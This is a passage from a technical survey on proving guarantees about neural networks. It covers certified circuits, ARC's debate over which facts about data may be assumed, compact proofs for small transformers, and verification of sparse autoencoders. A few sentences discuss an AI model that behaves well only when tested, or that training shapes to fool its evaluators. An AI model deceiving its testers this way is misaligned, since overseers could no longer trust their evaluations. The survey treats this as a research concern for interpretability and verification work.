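Here $K$ is 300, so a proved limit of 1% becomes 300%, which is vacuous. A limit of one in a million would become 0.03%, which is still useful. There may be no finite $K$ for someone who writes jailbreaks, because they can choose inputs that ordinary text never contains.

Counting failures is also the easy case, because each input contributes either 0 or 1. The loss on a single input has no such limit. If one text in 1,000 has a loss of 10,000, those texts add 10 to the average, but a random sample of 100 texts has a 90% chance of including none of them. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that wants to explain the behaviour of networks mathematically, says that in its own work ARC never infers that a model's average loss is low from a low loss on 100 random inputs.

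### A guarantee relative to a list of examples

Researchers who search for circuits often specify a concept by a finite dataset, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles. A theorem over such a dataset is easy to prove, but it covers no other inputs. The circuit also depends on the dataset, so swapping a few photographs for equally good ones may change which neurons the search returns.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this. It covers every dataset that one can reach from the original by at most $r$ edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Their method works with any search algorithm:

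1. Delete each example independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and run the search on what is left.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often each neuron (or connection) ends up in the circuit.
3. Put a neuron in the certified circuit if its share of runs is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, certify it as out if its share is reliably below $1-\tau$, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out.

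The guarantee rests on a short argument. Take two datasets that differ by $r$ edits. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ the random deletions remove every example in which they differ, and then the search sees the same data in both cases. So if a neuron's share is above $\tau$ on the original, its share on the edited dataset is above $\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r})$. This remains a majority as long as

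$$r \le \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}}$$

For images, Anani and colleagues use $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. The right-hand side is then 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit to a list of 50 images. For GPT-2, it covers 59 edits, but this requires deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt out of 100 in each run.

The shares are estimates, and the arithmetic is the same as with the 300 inputs. If a neuron is in the circuit in all 1,000 runs, its true share is at least 98.5%, even if a 0.1% risk of error is divided among all 3,840 candidate neurons of the image network ResNet-101.

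The paper's theorem is that a certified neuron stays certified after the edits, but this argument proves only that the neuron keeps its majority. Suppose a search includes a certain neuron unless one particular photograph is present. On a dataset without that photograph, the neuron's share of the votes is 100%. If somebody adds the photograph, the share drops to 60%, because the random deletions remove it 60% of the time. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so the method abstains and the certified circuit changes. The argument does prove a slightly weaker guarantee, that no neuron certified as in the circuit will be voted out.

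On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the certified circuits kept 34% of ResNet-101's neurons and scored 95%, while ordinary circuits at their best size kept 70% and scored 83%. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that fool classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the ordinary ones 60%. On three language tasks, the certified circuits matched the ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections. The method also dropped some neurons that look like distractions, such as those that respond to hands and wrists for the class "digital watch".

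Anani and colleagues score an image circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and counting how many images of the circuit's own class the network still assigns to that class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would therefore score 100%. The circuits score much higher than the whole network they are supposed to explain, which scores 78% on ImageNet and 7% on ImageNet-A. They also scored 98% on a set of pictures whose objects belong to none of the network's classes. This suggests that part of the gain comes from a bias towards the circuit's class.

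Anani and colleagues state that the guarantee is relative to a concept dataset. It concerns what the search returns and does not limit failures on new images. If all 50 crocodiles in the dataset were lying in mud, a neuron that detects mud could be perfectly stable.

### Why "Obama" follows "Barack"

For a language model, the inputs of most interest are real text, and a theorem about real text needs facts about that text. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, came to think that ARC's plans were most likely to fail at this point. ARC hoped to explain everything a network does in a mathematical language that other programs could then use. Matolcsi objected that some things a network does have no explanation inside it. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of an election and everything that led up to it. None of that history is in the weights, so within the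 network the continuation is just an unexplained regularity in the training data.

Some facts must therefore be taken as given, and it is unclear which. If we accept too many, the explanation becomes worthless. For example, it may also be a regularity in the data that the model behaves well whenever it is tested. If we accept this without explanation, we assume, without evidence, that the model is not deceiving its testers.

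An explanation can also include too much. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and that uses both facts but has no theory connecting them. By most standards, an explanation of the model's behaviour would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. But a search that rewards such connections might rediscover Newton's theory, which the model itself doesn't contain. The search could continue like this without limit and might never reach the facts that bear on deception. Ideally, the explanation would contain exactly as much knowledge as the model does, but Matolcsi doubts that "what the model knows" can be defined well enough. Another ARC researcher first hoped to postpone the problem, then conceded that no realistic application to safety could avoid it.

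In 2026 Paul Christiano, who had just returned to ARC as executive director, replied to Matolcsi that the group had changed its mind about where brute facts are allowed. ARC used to expect that some purely logical facts would have to count as regularities, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. Christiano found that frightening, because someone who accepts the queen's value as a brute fact has no clear reason to reject "the model tells the truth" as another. ARC now holds that everything about a purely computational system has to be explained. Given a chess network, the rules and a particular opponent, one should be able to work out how much losing a queen lowers the network's chance of winning. ARC now allows regularities only when inputs come from an unknown distribution.

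An example shows how this would divide up a theorem. Take the claim that a model's top prediction after "Barack" is right at least 95% of the time. It follows from two statements:

- On every text in some set $S$ that ends in "Barack", the model's top prediction is "Obama".
- Of the places where "Barack" occurs in real text, at least 95% have a preceding text in $S$ and "Obama" as the next word.

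Somebody could in principle prove the statement about the model's predictions, since it is about weights. The theorem assumes the statement about real text, which has to come from counting.

The ARC researcher quoted earlier explains why ARC is willing to sample the world but not to rely on samples of the model's behaviour. Nobody can calculate from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so that has to come from samples. Training has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world in that way.

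In a simple case, this is more accurate than ordinary testing. Suppose the inputs are numbers from a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and we want the average of $f(x) = x^2$. We can average $x^2$ over $T$ samples, or use the samples to estimate the mean $\mu$ and then calculate $\mu^2 + 1$. If the true mean is 1, the expected squared error is $6/T$ for direct averaging and about $4/T$ for estimating the mean first. The lower error comes entirely from knowing that the distribution is a bell curve with variance 1, and nobody knows of a comparable family of distributions that includes the distribution of real text.

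Christiano's reply also addresses the worry that a premise about the inputs could hide the assumption that "the model $M$ always behaves well". Such a premise could suppose that the world produces texts at random and discards any on which $M$ would misbehave. But a description of that world has to include $M$, so it is about as complicated as $M$ itself, and ARC would prefer simpler facts, such as "Obama follows Barack". The facts about apples and the Moon would presumably be stated as one premise or two, depending on which form predicts the data more efficiently, since ARC intends to learn facts about the environment much as models do.

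The division between computation and data seems right, and it is what a theorem needs anyway: premises about $D$ and conclusions about the network. It settles less about which premises to choose. Christiano grants that deciding which facts about the data to model is still a question of where to spend limited effort, and the preference for simple facts has yet to face a real model. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), separating what a model has learned about its environment from its computational machinery is one of ARC's most ambitious goals, which Christiano gives about a 10% chance of success before AI overtakes the group's work. (How ARC estimates a network's average behaviour without running samples is the subject of a later section.)

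### A generative model as the domain

The unknown distribution could also be replaced by a known one. A generative model $g$ turns random numbers $s$ into artificial texts or images, so its weights define a distribution exactly, and the failure rate becomes

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}[\,g(s) \text{ is a failure}\,]$$

with $s$ drawn from a standard bell curve in many dimensions. If the failure condition is formal too, nothing in this expression is undefined. It resembles the simulator used earlier as a proxy for "pedestrian", except that $g$ has learned from real data what its scenes should look like.

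Verifiers already work on problems of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark from Stony Brook University in which a generator draws the view from a car, with another vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate matches the requested distance. The pictures are at most 64 by 64 pixels. A proof would show that the two networks agree, whether or not the pictures look like any real road. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which uses generative models to describe realistic changes in the data, acknowledges the obvious limitation that the guarantee is only as good as the network in the specification.

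Matolcsi thinks the proposal only moves the problem to the generator. The generator learned from real data that "Obama" follows "Barack", so explaining what happens on its texts requires explaining the generator. Someone in the discussion replied that the generator has to be trained anyway, so explaining it along the way might add little work. Matolcsi answered that at some point one still has to explain a network trained on real data.

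The objection is strong against an explanation of the kind ARC wants, but a theorem requires less. A proof that limits the failure rate under $g$ doesn't have to explain why $g$ writes "Obama" after "Barack". It can take the weights of $g$ as given numbers, just as the theorem about number tokens took the embeddings. The difficulty then becomes length, as it does when a second network supplies the labels.

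It also appears as a difference between $g$ and the real distribution of inputs. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any one set of inputs. The failure rates under $g$ and on real inputs can't differ by more than $d$, but $d$ is usually large. If some program can tell real texts from generated ones with 90% accuracy when it sees equal numbers of each, then $d$ is at least 0.8. Even if we had proved a failure rate of 1% under $g$, this bound would allow a rate of 81% on real text. The actual difference may well be tiny for the failures we care about, but we would have to find that out by sampling.

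Abu Zaid and colleagues use the generative model differently, and I think more promisingly for proof, to mark out a set. Their model is a flow, a network $F$ that one can run in both directions. It turns random numbers into images, and it can also take an image back to its numbers and calculate how probable the image is. They build $F$ so that it stretches volume by the same factor everywhere. The most probable images then come from the most probable random numbers, and these form a simple shape around zero:

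$$U_q = \{\,F(z) : \|z\|_1 \le r(q)\,\}$$

Here $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, and the radius $r(q)$ is chosen so that $U_q$ contains a share $q$ of the flow's images, say 95%. This makes "typical digits" a set that a verifier can search. When Abu Zaid and colleagues searched such a set for low-confidence zeros and nines, the verifier returned counterexamples from the data distribution rather than noise.

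If there had been no counterexamples, the theorem would have covered every image in $U_q$, and a program could check whether each new image belongs to $U_q$. A car could rely on the theorem for images inside the set and slow down for the others. One could estimate how often real images fall outside the set by sampling 3 million of them, without asking a person to judge any. That estimate would still stop being valid when it started to rain, but the theorem would continue to hold, and the program would detect that more images were falling outside $U_q$.

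## What has been proved about the insides of trained networks?

Some tasks avoid the difficulties with content and domain. "The largest of these four numbers" has an exact definition, and a network that accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 63 has finitely many possible inputs. Researchers have trained small networks on a few tasks like this, worked out how the networks solve them, and turned the explanations into proofs. For these tasks, the only one of the four needs still in doubt is a derivation short enough to check.

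### A program that reads the weights

Most of this work follows a template from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

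$$\forall \theta:\quad C(\theta) \le \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,N_\theta(x) \text{ is the correct answer for } x\,]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $N_\theta$ for the network with those weights. To complete the proof, one runs $C$ on a particular trained network and records every step. If $C$ returns 0.95, it is a theorem that this network is right on at least 95% of $D$. The general argument is short compared with the record of the run, so in practice the length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations $C$ performs. This measure includes only the work of checking, not the time researchers spend studying the network beforehand, as Gross explains to Filan (2025) in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*.

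At one extreme, a program that returns 0 for every network takes almost no compute and is always valid, but its bound is vacuous. At the other, a program that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy but requires the full computation. Running the network on half the inputs and counting the rest as wrong proves an accuracy of at most 50%. A proof is only interesting if it improves on this trade-off between compute and tightness of the bound, which requires some knowledge of how the network works.

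In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues give a program the network's weights along with an interpretation that serves as a hint. The program must return a valid bound even if the interpretation is nonsense. A false interpretation can therefore lead to a weak theorem but not a false one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test for any mechanistic explanation, in which a tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one.

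### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Each network has one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and its activations have 32 entries. After the fourth number, the network scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of inputs.

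These networks are so simple that one can write their scores in terms of three tables. Apart from some small effects of position, the score of answer $w$ for the input $(t_1, t_2, t_3, t_4)$ is

$$\ell_w = D(t_4, w) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\, V(t_i, w), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp A(t_4, t_i)}{\sum_j \exp A(t_4, t_j)}$$

The table $A$ determines how much attention the last position gives to each number. $V$ contains what a number adds to each answer's score when it receives all the attention, and $D$ contains what the last number adds directly. Each table is 64 by 64, and a computer can calculate every entry by multiplying the network's weight matrices.

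Gross and colleagues found that $A$ hardly depends on the last number and rises steadily with the number that receives the attention. Each increase of 1 in that number adds about 1.24 to $A$, which multiplies the attention by $e^{1.24}$, or about 3.4. $V$ copies the number that receives the attention. For example, attention to 42 raises the score of the answer 42 by about 22 more than it raises the scores of the other answers on average. The entries of $D$ are small, typically about 2.5.

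On the input (5, 42, 41, 17), a network with these average values puts 77% of its attention on 42 and 23% on 41. The answer 42 then gains about 17 points and the answer 41 about 5. On the harder input (41, 41, 42, 41), the 42 gets 53% of the attention and the three 41s share 47%. The answer 42 then leads by only 1.5 points, and the entries of $D$ that the explanation treats as negligible could reverse that lead. A proof must therefore also bound the parts that the explanation leaves out.

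One can also prove claims about the tables themselves, and much more easily. To check whether every number copies itself best, one compares each diagonal entry of $V$ with the rest of its row. In a typical network, this holds for numbers from about 7 upwards but can fail for the smallest ones. These failures make little difference to accuracy, since only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers below 7.

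### How an explanation shortens the proof

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It takes about $2^{47}$ operations and gives the exact accuracy. Each additional number in the input would multiply the work by at least 64, and 20 numbers would give about $10^{36}$ possible inputs.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that the network consists of these three tables. Let $m$ be the largest number in the input and $w$ a wrong answer. The network prefers $m$ to $w$ when $\ell_m - \ell_w$ is positive. Multiplying this difference by the positive sum $\sum_j \exp A(t_4, t_j)$ doesn't change its sign, and gives

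$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{4} g(t_i), \qquad g(t) = e^{A(t_4, t)}\big[\,V(t,m) - V(t,w) + D(t_4,m) - D(t_4,w)\,\big]$$

Once the largest number, the last number and the wrong answer are fixed, $g$ depends on one number at a time. For the input (10, 30, 42, 5) we have

$$S = g(10) + g(30) + g(42) + g(5)$$

which is exactly halfway between the values of $S$ for (10, 10, 42, 5) and (30, 30, 42, 5). If the network prefers 42 to $w$ on both of those, it must also do so on (10, 30, 42, 5). The same reasoning works for any input, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are only 87,360 ways to choose these three, apart from the number of copies of each.

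The resulting proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and shows that the networks are at least 95.3% accurate on average. This bound is below the true accuracy partly because position has a small effect and the program assumes the worst order of the numbers. The program also counts an input as wrong if any of the simpler inputs used to check it fails. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

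To use still fewer operations, the program must avoid checking every combination of three numbers. It can do this because attention grows with size. A number ten below the largest gets roughly 1/230,000 as much attention, so its effect on the scores hardly matters. The program can treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and assume the most harmful contribution that any of them could make. It treats $D$ similarly, first finding the worst case over all last numbers. This sub-cubic proof takes about $2^{21}$ operations and proves an accuracy of 70.2%.

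Assuming the worst case separately for each part of a score can make the bound much weaker than necessary. Suppose that one part is −10 when some number $y$ is large and 0 when $y$ is small, while another part is +10 when $y$ is large and 0 when it is small, give or take 0.1. The sum is never below −0.1. But if the program minimises the two parts separately, it combines a large $y$ in the first with a small $y$ in the second and gets −10.1. Moving the second part's average for each $y$ into the first part before minimising cancels the two tens and gives a bound of −0.1. This requires noticing that the second part depends almost entirely on $y$. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof's bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, while the number of operations stays about the same.

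Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. The figures below are averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified $A$ | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified $D$ | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
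| Sub-cubic, with a simplified $D$ and a cruder limit on the remainder | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The last bound amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. It comes from the same networks and the same approximation of $D$ as the row above. The programs differ only in how they bound what the approximation leaves out, so a loose proof can give a vacuous bound even when the explanation is good.

A less accurate explanation also weakens the bound. The simplified $A$ approximates the table by a rank-one matrix, which assigns each number a single size-related value regardless of the last number. The approximation fits very well on average, since the main component of $A$ is about 600 times larger than the next, but it fits some networks better than others. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds tended to be higher where the fit was better. For one family of proofs, the quality of the fit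 accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

Gross and colleagues could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about copying. They could see that $V$ copies, but not how the weight matrices produce the copying, so the program had to multiply the matrices out. Gross tells Filan that finding a proof of reasonable size seems to require understanding the network.

Random sampling could establish a higher accuracy than the short proofs do, but only at some level of confidence. A proof also identifies groups of inputs on which the network can't fail. Filan objects that someone worried about rare disasters would not care much about average accuracy. Gross replies that the proofs already divide the inputs into cases, so one can give the dangerous cases more weight or require that none of them fail, though the bounds may become much worse. That seems right, and it would matter a lot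 for the sub-cubic proof, which leaves about five million inputs unproved. ARC supported this project, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal.

### Neurons as rectangles

Unlike the Max-of-4 networks, which have no MLP neurons, the one-layer transformer studied in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) has 512. It adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11, and is correct on all 3,481 possible inputs. Earlier researchers had described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but had checked the step between them only by trying every input.

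The network represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and does so at four speeds, 12, 18, 21 and 22. At speed $k$, adding 1 to the number turns the angle by $\omega = 2\pi k/59$. Almost every neuron works mainly at one speed and has its own offset $\varphi_i$. Given the inputs $a$ and $b$, its activation is roughly proportional to $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(\omega(a+b)/2 + \varphi_i)]$, and it adds this activation to the score of each answer $c$ with a weight proportional to $\cos(\omega c + 2\varphi_i)$. Yip and colleagues noticed that the output offset is almost exactly twice the input offset, and that the offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

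Adding up many such neurons is a way of approximating an integral, and this integral has a simple value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{\omega}{2}(a+b) + \varphi\big)\big]\,\cos(\omega c + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

To see why, let $u = \varphi + \omega(a+b)/2$. The second cosine becomes $\cos(2u - \omega(a+b-c))$, which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part integrates to zero by symmetry. The cosine part gives $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$ times the integral of $\cos u \cos 2u$ from $-\pi/2$ to $\pi/2$, which is 2/3. The result is largest when $c$ equals $a + b$ modulo 59, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

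Each neuron can therefore be drawn as a rectangle under a curve. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the neuron's offset, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so at a distance $s$ from the offset the curve can differ from the top of the rectangle by at most $2s$. Adding up these bounds takes one pass through the neurons and proves a limit on the error that holds for all $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once.

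Yip and colleagues add a small allowance for output offsets that aren't exactly double. They also split $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ into $x/2$, which is linear and easy to handle directly, and $|x|/2$. The following errors apply to the $|x|/2$ part. A value of 1 would make the bound vacuous.

| Speed | Proved limit on the relative error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 18 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
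| 21 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 22 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The proved limits are more than ten times too high. When the rectangles cover too much in one place and too little next to it, the errors partly cancel, but the proof adds them up as if they didn't. Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for the cancellation without much computation. They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them each neuron had the same speed on its input and output sides. Where the actual errors in these 100 networks were below 0.1, the median proved limit was 0.40, compared with 0.85 from a naive bound.

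This theorem is weaker than the one for Max-of-4 in that it doesn't state how often the network is right. But it is more directly about the network's insides, since it limits how far a group of neurons can depart from a specific mathematical function.

The neurons' activations also contain a factor of $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$, which should make the scores almost useless for pairs where it is near zero. But a formula without this factor fits the actual scores better than one with it ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker signal in each neuron at twice its main speed. A similar integral shows that this signal adds a term proportional to $-\cos(\omega(a-b))\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which favours the correct answer just where the main signal is weak.

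### Combining permutations

Wu and colleagues apply the template to a task with more structure. A network with a single hidden layer is given two permutations of five objects, or ways of rearranging them, and must predict the permutation that results from performing one after the other. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs of inputs. Two earlier teams had examined such networks and proposed competing explanations of how they work.

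The explanation that Wu and colleagues propose uses geometry. One can place five points at equal distances from one another on a sphere in four-dimensional space, and every permutation $x$ then corresponds to a rotation or reflection $\rho(x)$ that shuffles the points in the same way. (For four objects, the points would be the corners of a tetrahedron.) In the ideal case, there is a neuron for each ordered pair of points $b$ and $b'$, and together these neurons give the candidate answer $z$ the score

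$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} \big(b \cdot \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b'\big)\, R(b, b'), \qquad R(b, b') = \mathrm{ReLU}[\,a \cdot (b - b')\,]$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector. The permutations enter only through the combination $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$. This is the identity, the permutation that moves nothing, exactly when $z$ is the correct answer. All 14,400 cases therefore come down to the question of whether the score is highest at the identity.

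For the five points it is, and the proof is short. Write $\sigma$ for the combination $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$, and let the points have length 1. The dot product of a point with itself is 1, and with any other point it is −1/4. Substituting these values gives

$$f = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{b,\,b'} R(b, b') - \tfrac{5}{4}\sum_{b'} R(\sigma b', b')$$

The first sum doesn't depend on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is the identity, every term of the second sum is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$. If it isn't, and the five points lie at different heights along $a$, then $\sigma$ moves at least one point to a greater height, so the second sum is positive and the score is lower.

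Real networks only approximate this formula, and they combine several circuits of this kind. Wu and colleagues' program therefore builds an ideal network from the interpretation and needs just one run to find the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. It then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. For each pair of inputs where the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also give the correct answer.

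They trained 100 networks on this task. The program took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks and proved nothing for about half. The average accuracy it proved across all 100 was 50.4%. Its speed advantage would grow with larger sets of permutations, because the computation it needs increases with the square of the number of permutations, while brute force's increases with the cube.

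When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many didn't fit the explanation. In some, the vector $a$ varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, neurons for some pairs of points were missing. Either defect breaks the symmetry argument. For the 55 networks with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7%.

According to one of the earlier explanations, each neuron treats certain groups of permutations alike. Wu and colleagues also turned this explanation into a program, which proved a bound of 0% for every network. The observation is true, but it doesn't specify enough about how the neurons combine, and the program had to assume the worst about everything unspecified. Wu and colleagues do not treat the result as a refutation, because an informal explanation can be turned into a program in more than one way, and a better choice might have given a better bound.

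The earlier team had supported its explanation with interventions, but the same interventions gave results in the same direction on a network for which that explanation can't be right. A good bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention of this kind, though a bad bound is only a reason to look more closely.

### From learned features to a proof

People had to devise each of these proofs by hand, for one task and one type of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build such a proof from the features learned by a second network, called a crosscoder. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on many layers at once, so one list of latents has to describe the activations at all of them. In principle, this permits a general method, which is to calculate how well the model would perform if the crosscoder's description were exact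 and then bound the description's error at each layer.

This takes less computation than running the model only if one can follow each latent through a layer separately. To do so, the recipe keeps the latent with the largest effect on each neuron and counts all the others as error. The researchers tried it on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the largest latent accounted for only 30% of the latents' total effect on a neuron, on average. Training crosscoders with a penalty on the other latents raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. In one layer, such a crosscoder kept 63% of its performance when the researchers deleted all but the largest latent at each neuron, compared with 10% for an ordinary one.

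The bounds are non-vacuous within a single MLP layer. For the whole model they are vacuous, because the errors compound from layer to layer.

### Circuits that provably agree with the network

Verification software offers another route, which requires no understanding of the network at all. Instead of asking how accurate a network is, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* asks whether a circuit gives nearly the same outputs as the network it comes from. Hadad, Katz and Bassan, who carried out this work, place the network next to a copy of itself and give both the same input. In the copy, they set everything outside the circuit to zero. A verifier then tries to prove that

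$$\forall x \in R:\quad \| f_{\text{circuit}}(x) - f_{\text{network}}(x) \| \le \delta$$

where $R$ is a region of slightly altered images around some examples and $\delta$ is the difference one tolerates. To find a small circuit, the method starts from the whole network and goes through its parts one by one, removing a part for good if the verifier can still prove the statement without it.

They compared these circuits with ones found by the usual method of testing each removal only on sample images. The networks are small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions. A part is a neuron in the network for handwritten digits and a filter (a group of neurons with shared weights) in the others.

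| Images | Parts in ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that agree throughout $R$ | Parts in certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

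The certified circuits agree throughout the region in every case and are only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. They take much longer to find, however, since finding an ordinary circuit takes less than a second. The ordinary circuits failed surprisingly often, given how close the altered images are to the ones on which they had passed.

Setting the rest of the network to zero is rather artificial, since those parts might never be zero on a real image. A second guarantee covers every combination of values that the missing parts would have on some image in the region. Of the circuits found by fixing the missing parts at zero or at their averages, only 33% to 63% met this condition, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits took up to 90 minutes each.

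A certificate of this kind establishes that a circuit agrees with the network, but not what the circuit's parts mean or whether it is the only such circuit. A toy example from the same work shows that the circuit need not be unique. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and combines the outputs of six parts by exclusive or. One part computes $x_2$, two compute $x_1$, two compute "$x_1$ or $x_2$ but not both", and the last always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. The part that computes $x_2$ is a perfect circuit by itself. But one of the parts that compute $x_1$, combined with one of the "but not both" parts, also yields $x_2$ on every input. These two circuits share no parts, and each would pass the verifier with no error.

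The toy example also shows that "smallest" can mean several things. A circuit made of the part that computes $x_2$ and both parts that compute $x_1$ gives wrong answers if any one of the three is removed, but correct answers if both $x_1$ parts are removed together. A method that removes one part at a time can therefore stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a valid circuit always leaves it valid, and they give conditions on the two guarantees that ensure this property.

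### Verifying the stand-ins in language models

In the same way, a verifier can compare an SAE with the language model it is used to interpret. Ladner and Althoff (2026) do this, mainly for GPT-2, in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They take a sentence, make variants by substituting synonyms, collect the variants' activations at one layer, and draw a region around them. A verifier then looks for the smallest $\delta$ such that, everywhere in the region, every entry of the SAE's reconstruction is within $\delta$ of the true activation. They do the same for transcoders, which are like SAEs but approximate an MLP's output instead of reconstructing its input.

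At layer 1, the typical proved $\delta$ for the SAE was below 1, about as large as the changes the substitutions cause in the activations. The proved limits were larger in later layers. Direct attacks also found larger errors there, so the verifier's excess caution can't be the only reason. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the layer 6 SAE with the verifier's error limit in its training objective, the proved $\delta$ fell by about 90%, and the SAE used 81% fewer latents per token.

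Of the 20 latents most active on the original sentence, only two or three provably stay in the top 20 throughout the region, even after retraining. In one of the paper's examples, rewording a request about growing a pathogen changes the strongest latents from ones about cultures of microbes to ones about workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff think such changes come partly from the model itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changes GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time.

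This is about as close as anyone has come to a theorem about learned features in a pretrained language model. The unit is a latent of one particular SAE, the domain is a region around one sentence's activations at one layer, and the condition is that the latent ranks among the 20 strongest. All three have exact definitions, none of which uses the latent's label.

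## Why have these proofs not reached large models?

Even an exact statement about a latent in GPT-2 needs a proof short enough to check. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier with access only to a model's outputs may have to try every text in the domain, because any text it skips could be a counterexample. A shorter proof has to bound the difference between the network and a simpler description of it, as the proofs about small networks do. In large models, that bound is usually far too big.

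### Errors without a known pattern

Suppose an interpretation leaves out 10,000 small terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 100 in size. If their signs are random, most of them cancel, and the typical size of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100, \qquad \sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 = 1$$

Suppose the network's correct answer leads by 5 points. If the signs of the omitted terms were random, their total would exceed 5 less than once in a million times. But if the signs line up, the total could reach 100, and a proof that has to allow for that can't guarantee the correct answer. It can use a smaller bound only if it also shows that the signs don't line up. This is easy for a single input, because one can add up the terms. But the signs usually change with the input, so the proof has to show that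 they don't line up on any input. The weights come from training, so the proof can't assume that they behave randomly.

A remainder like this is called structureless error. The name is slightly misleading, because nobody has shown that the remainder has no structure. People don't know of any pattern in it that would let them bound its size with little computation.

Gross and colleagues met this problem even in the Max-of-4 networks. The attention table $A$ is a product of four factors, with the embedding matrix at each end and two other weight matrices in between. The whole table is very close to a rank-one table, and Gross tells Filan that deleting the rest of it probably even improves the network. To avoid multiplying the factors out, the researchers approximated the three distinct matrices separately, each as a main part plus a small remainder. Multiplying the four factors then gives 16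 products, 15 of which contain at least one remainder. Assuming the worst about how these combine gave an error limit orders of magnitude above the actual error, and a trivial bound on accuracy.

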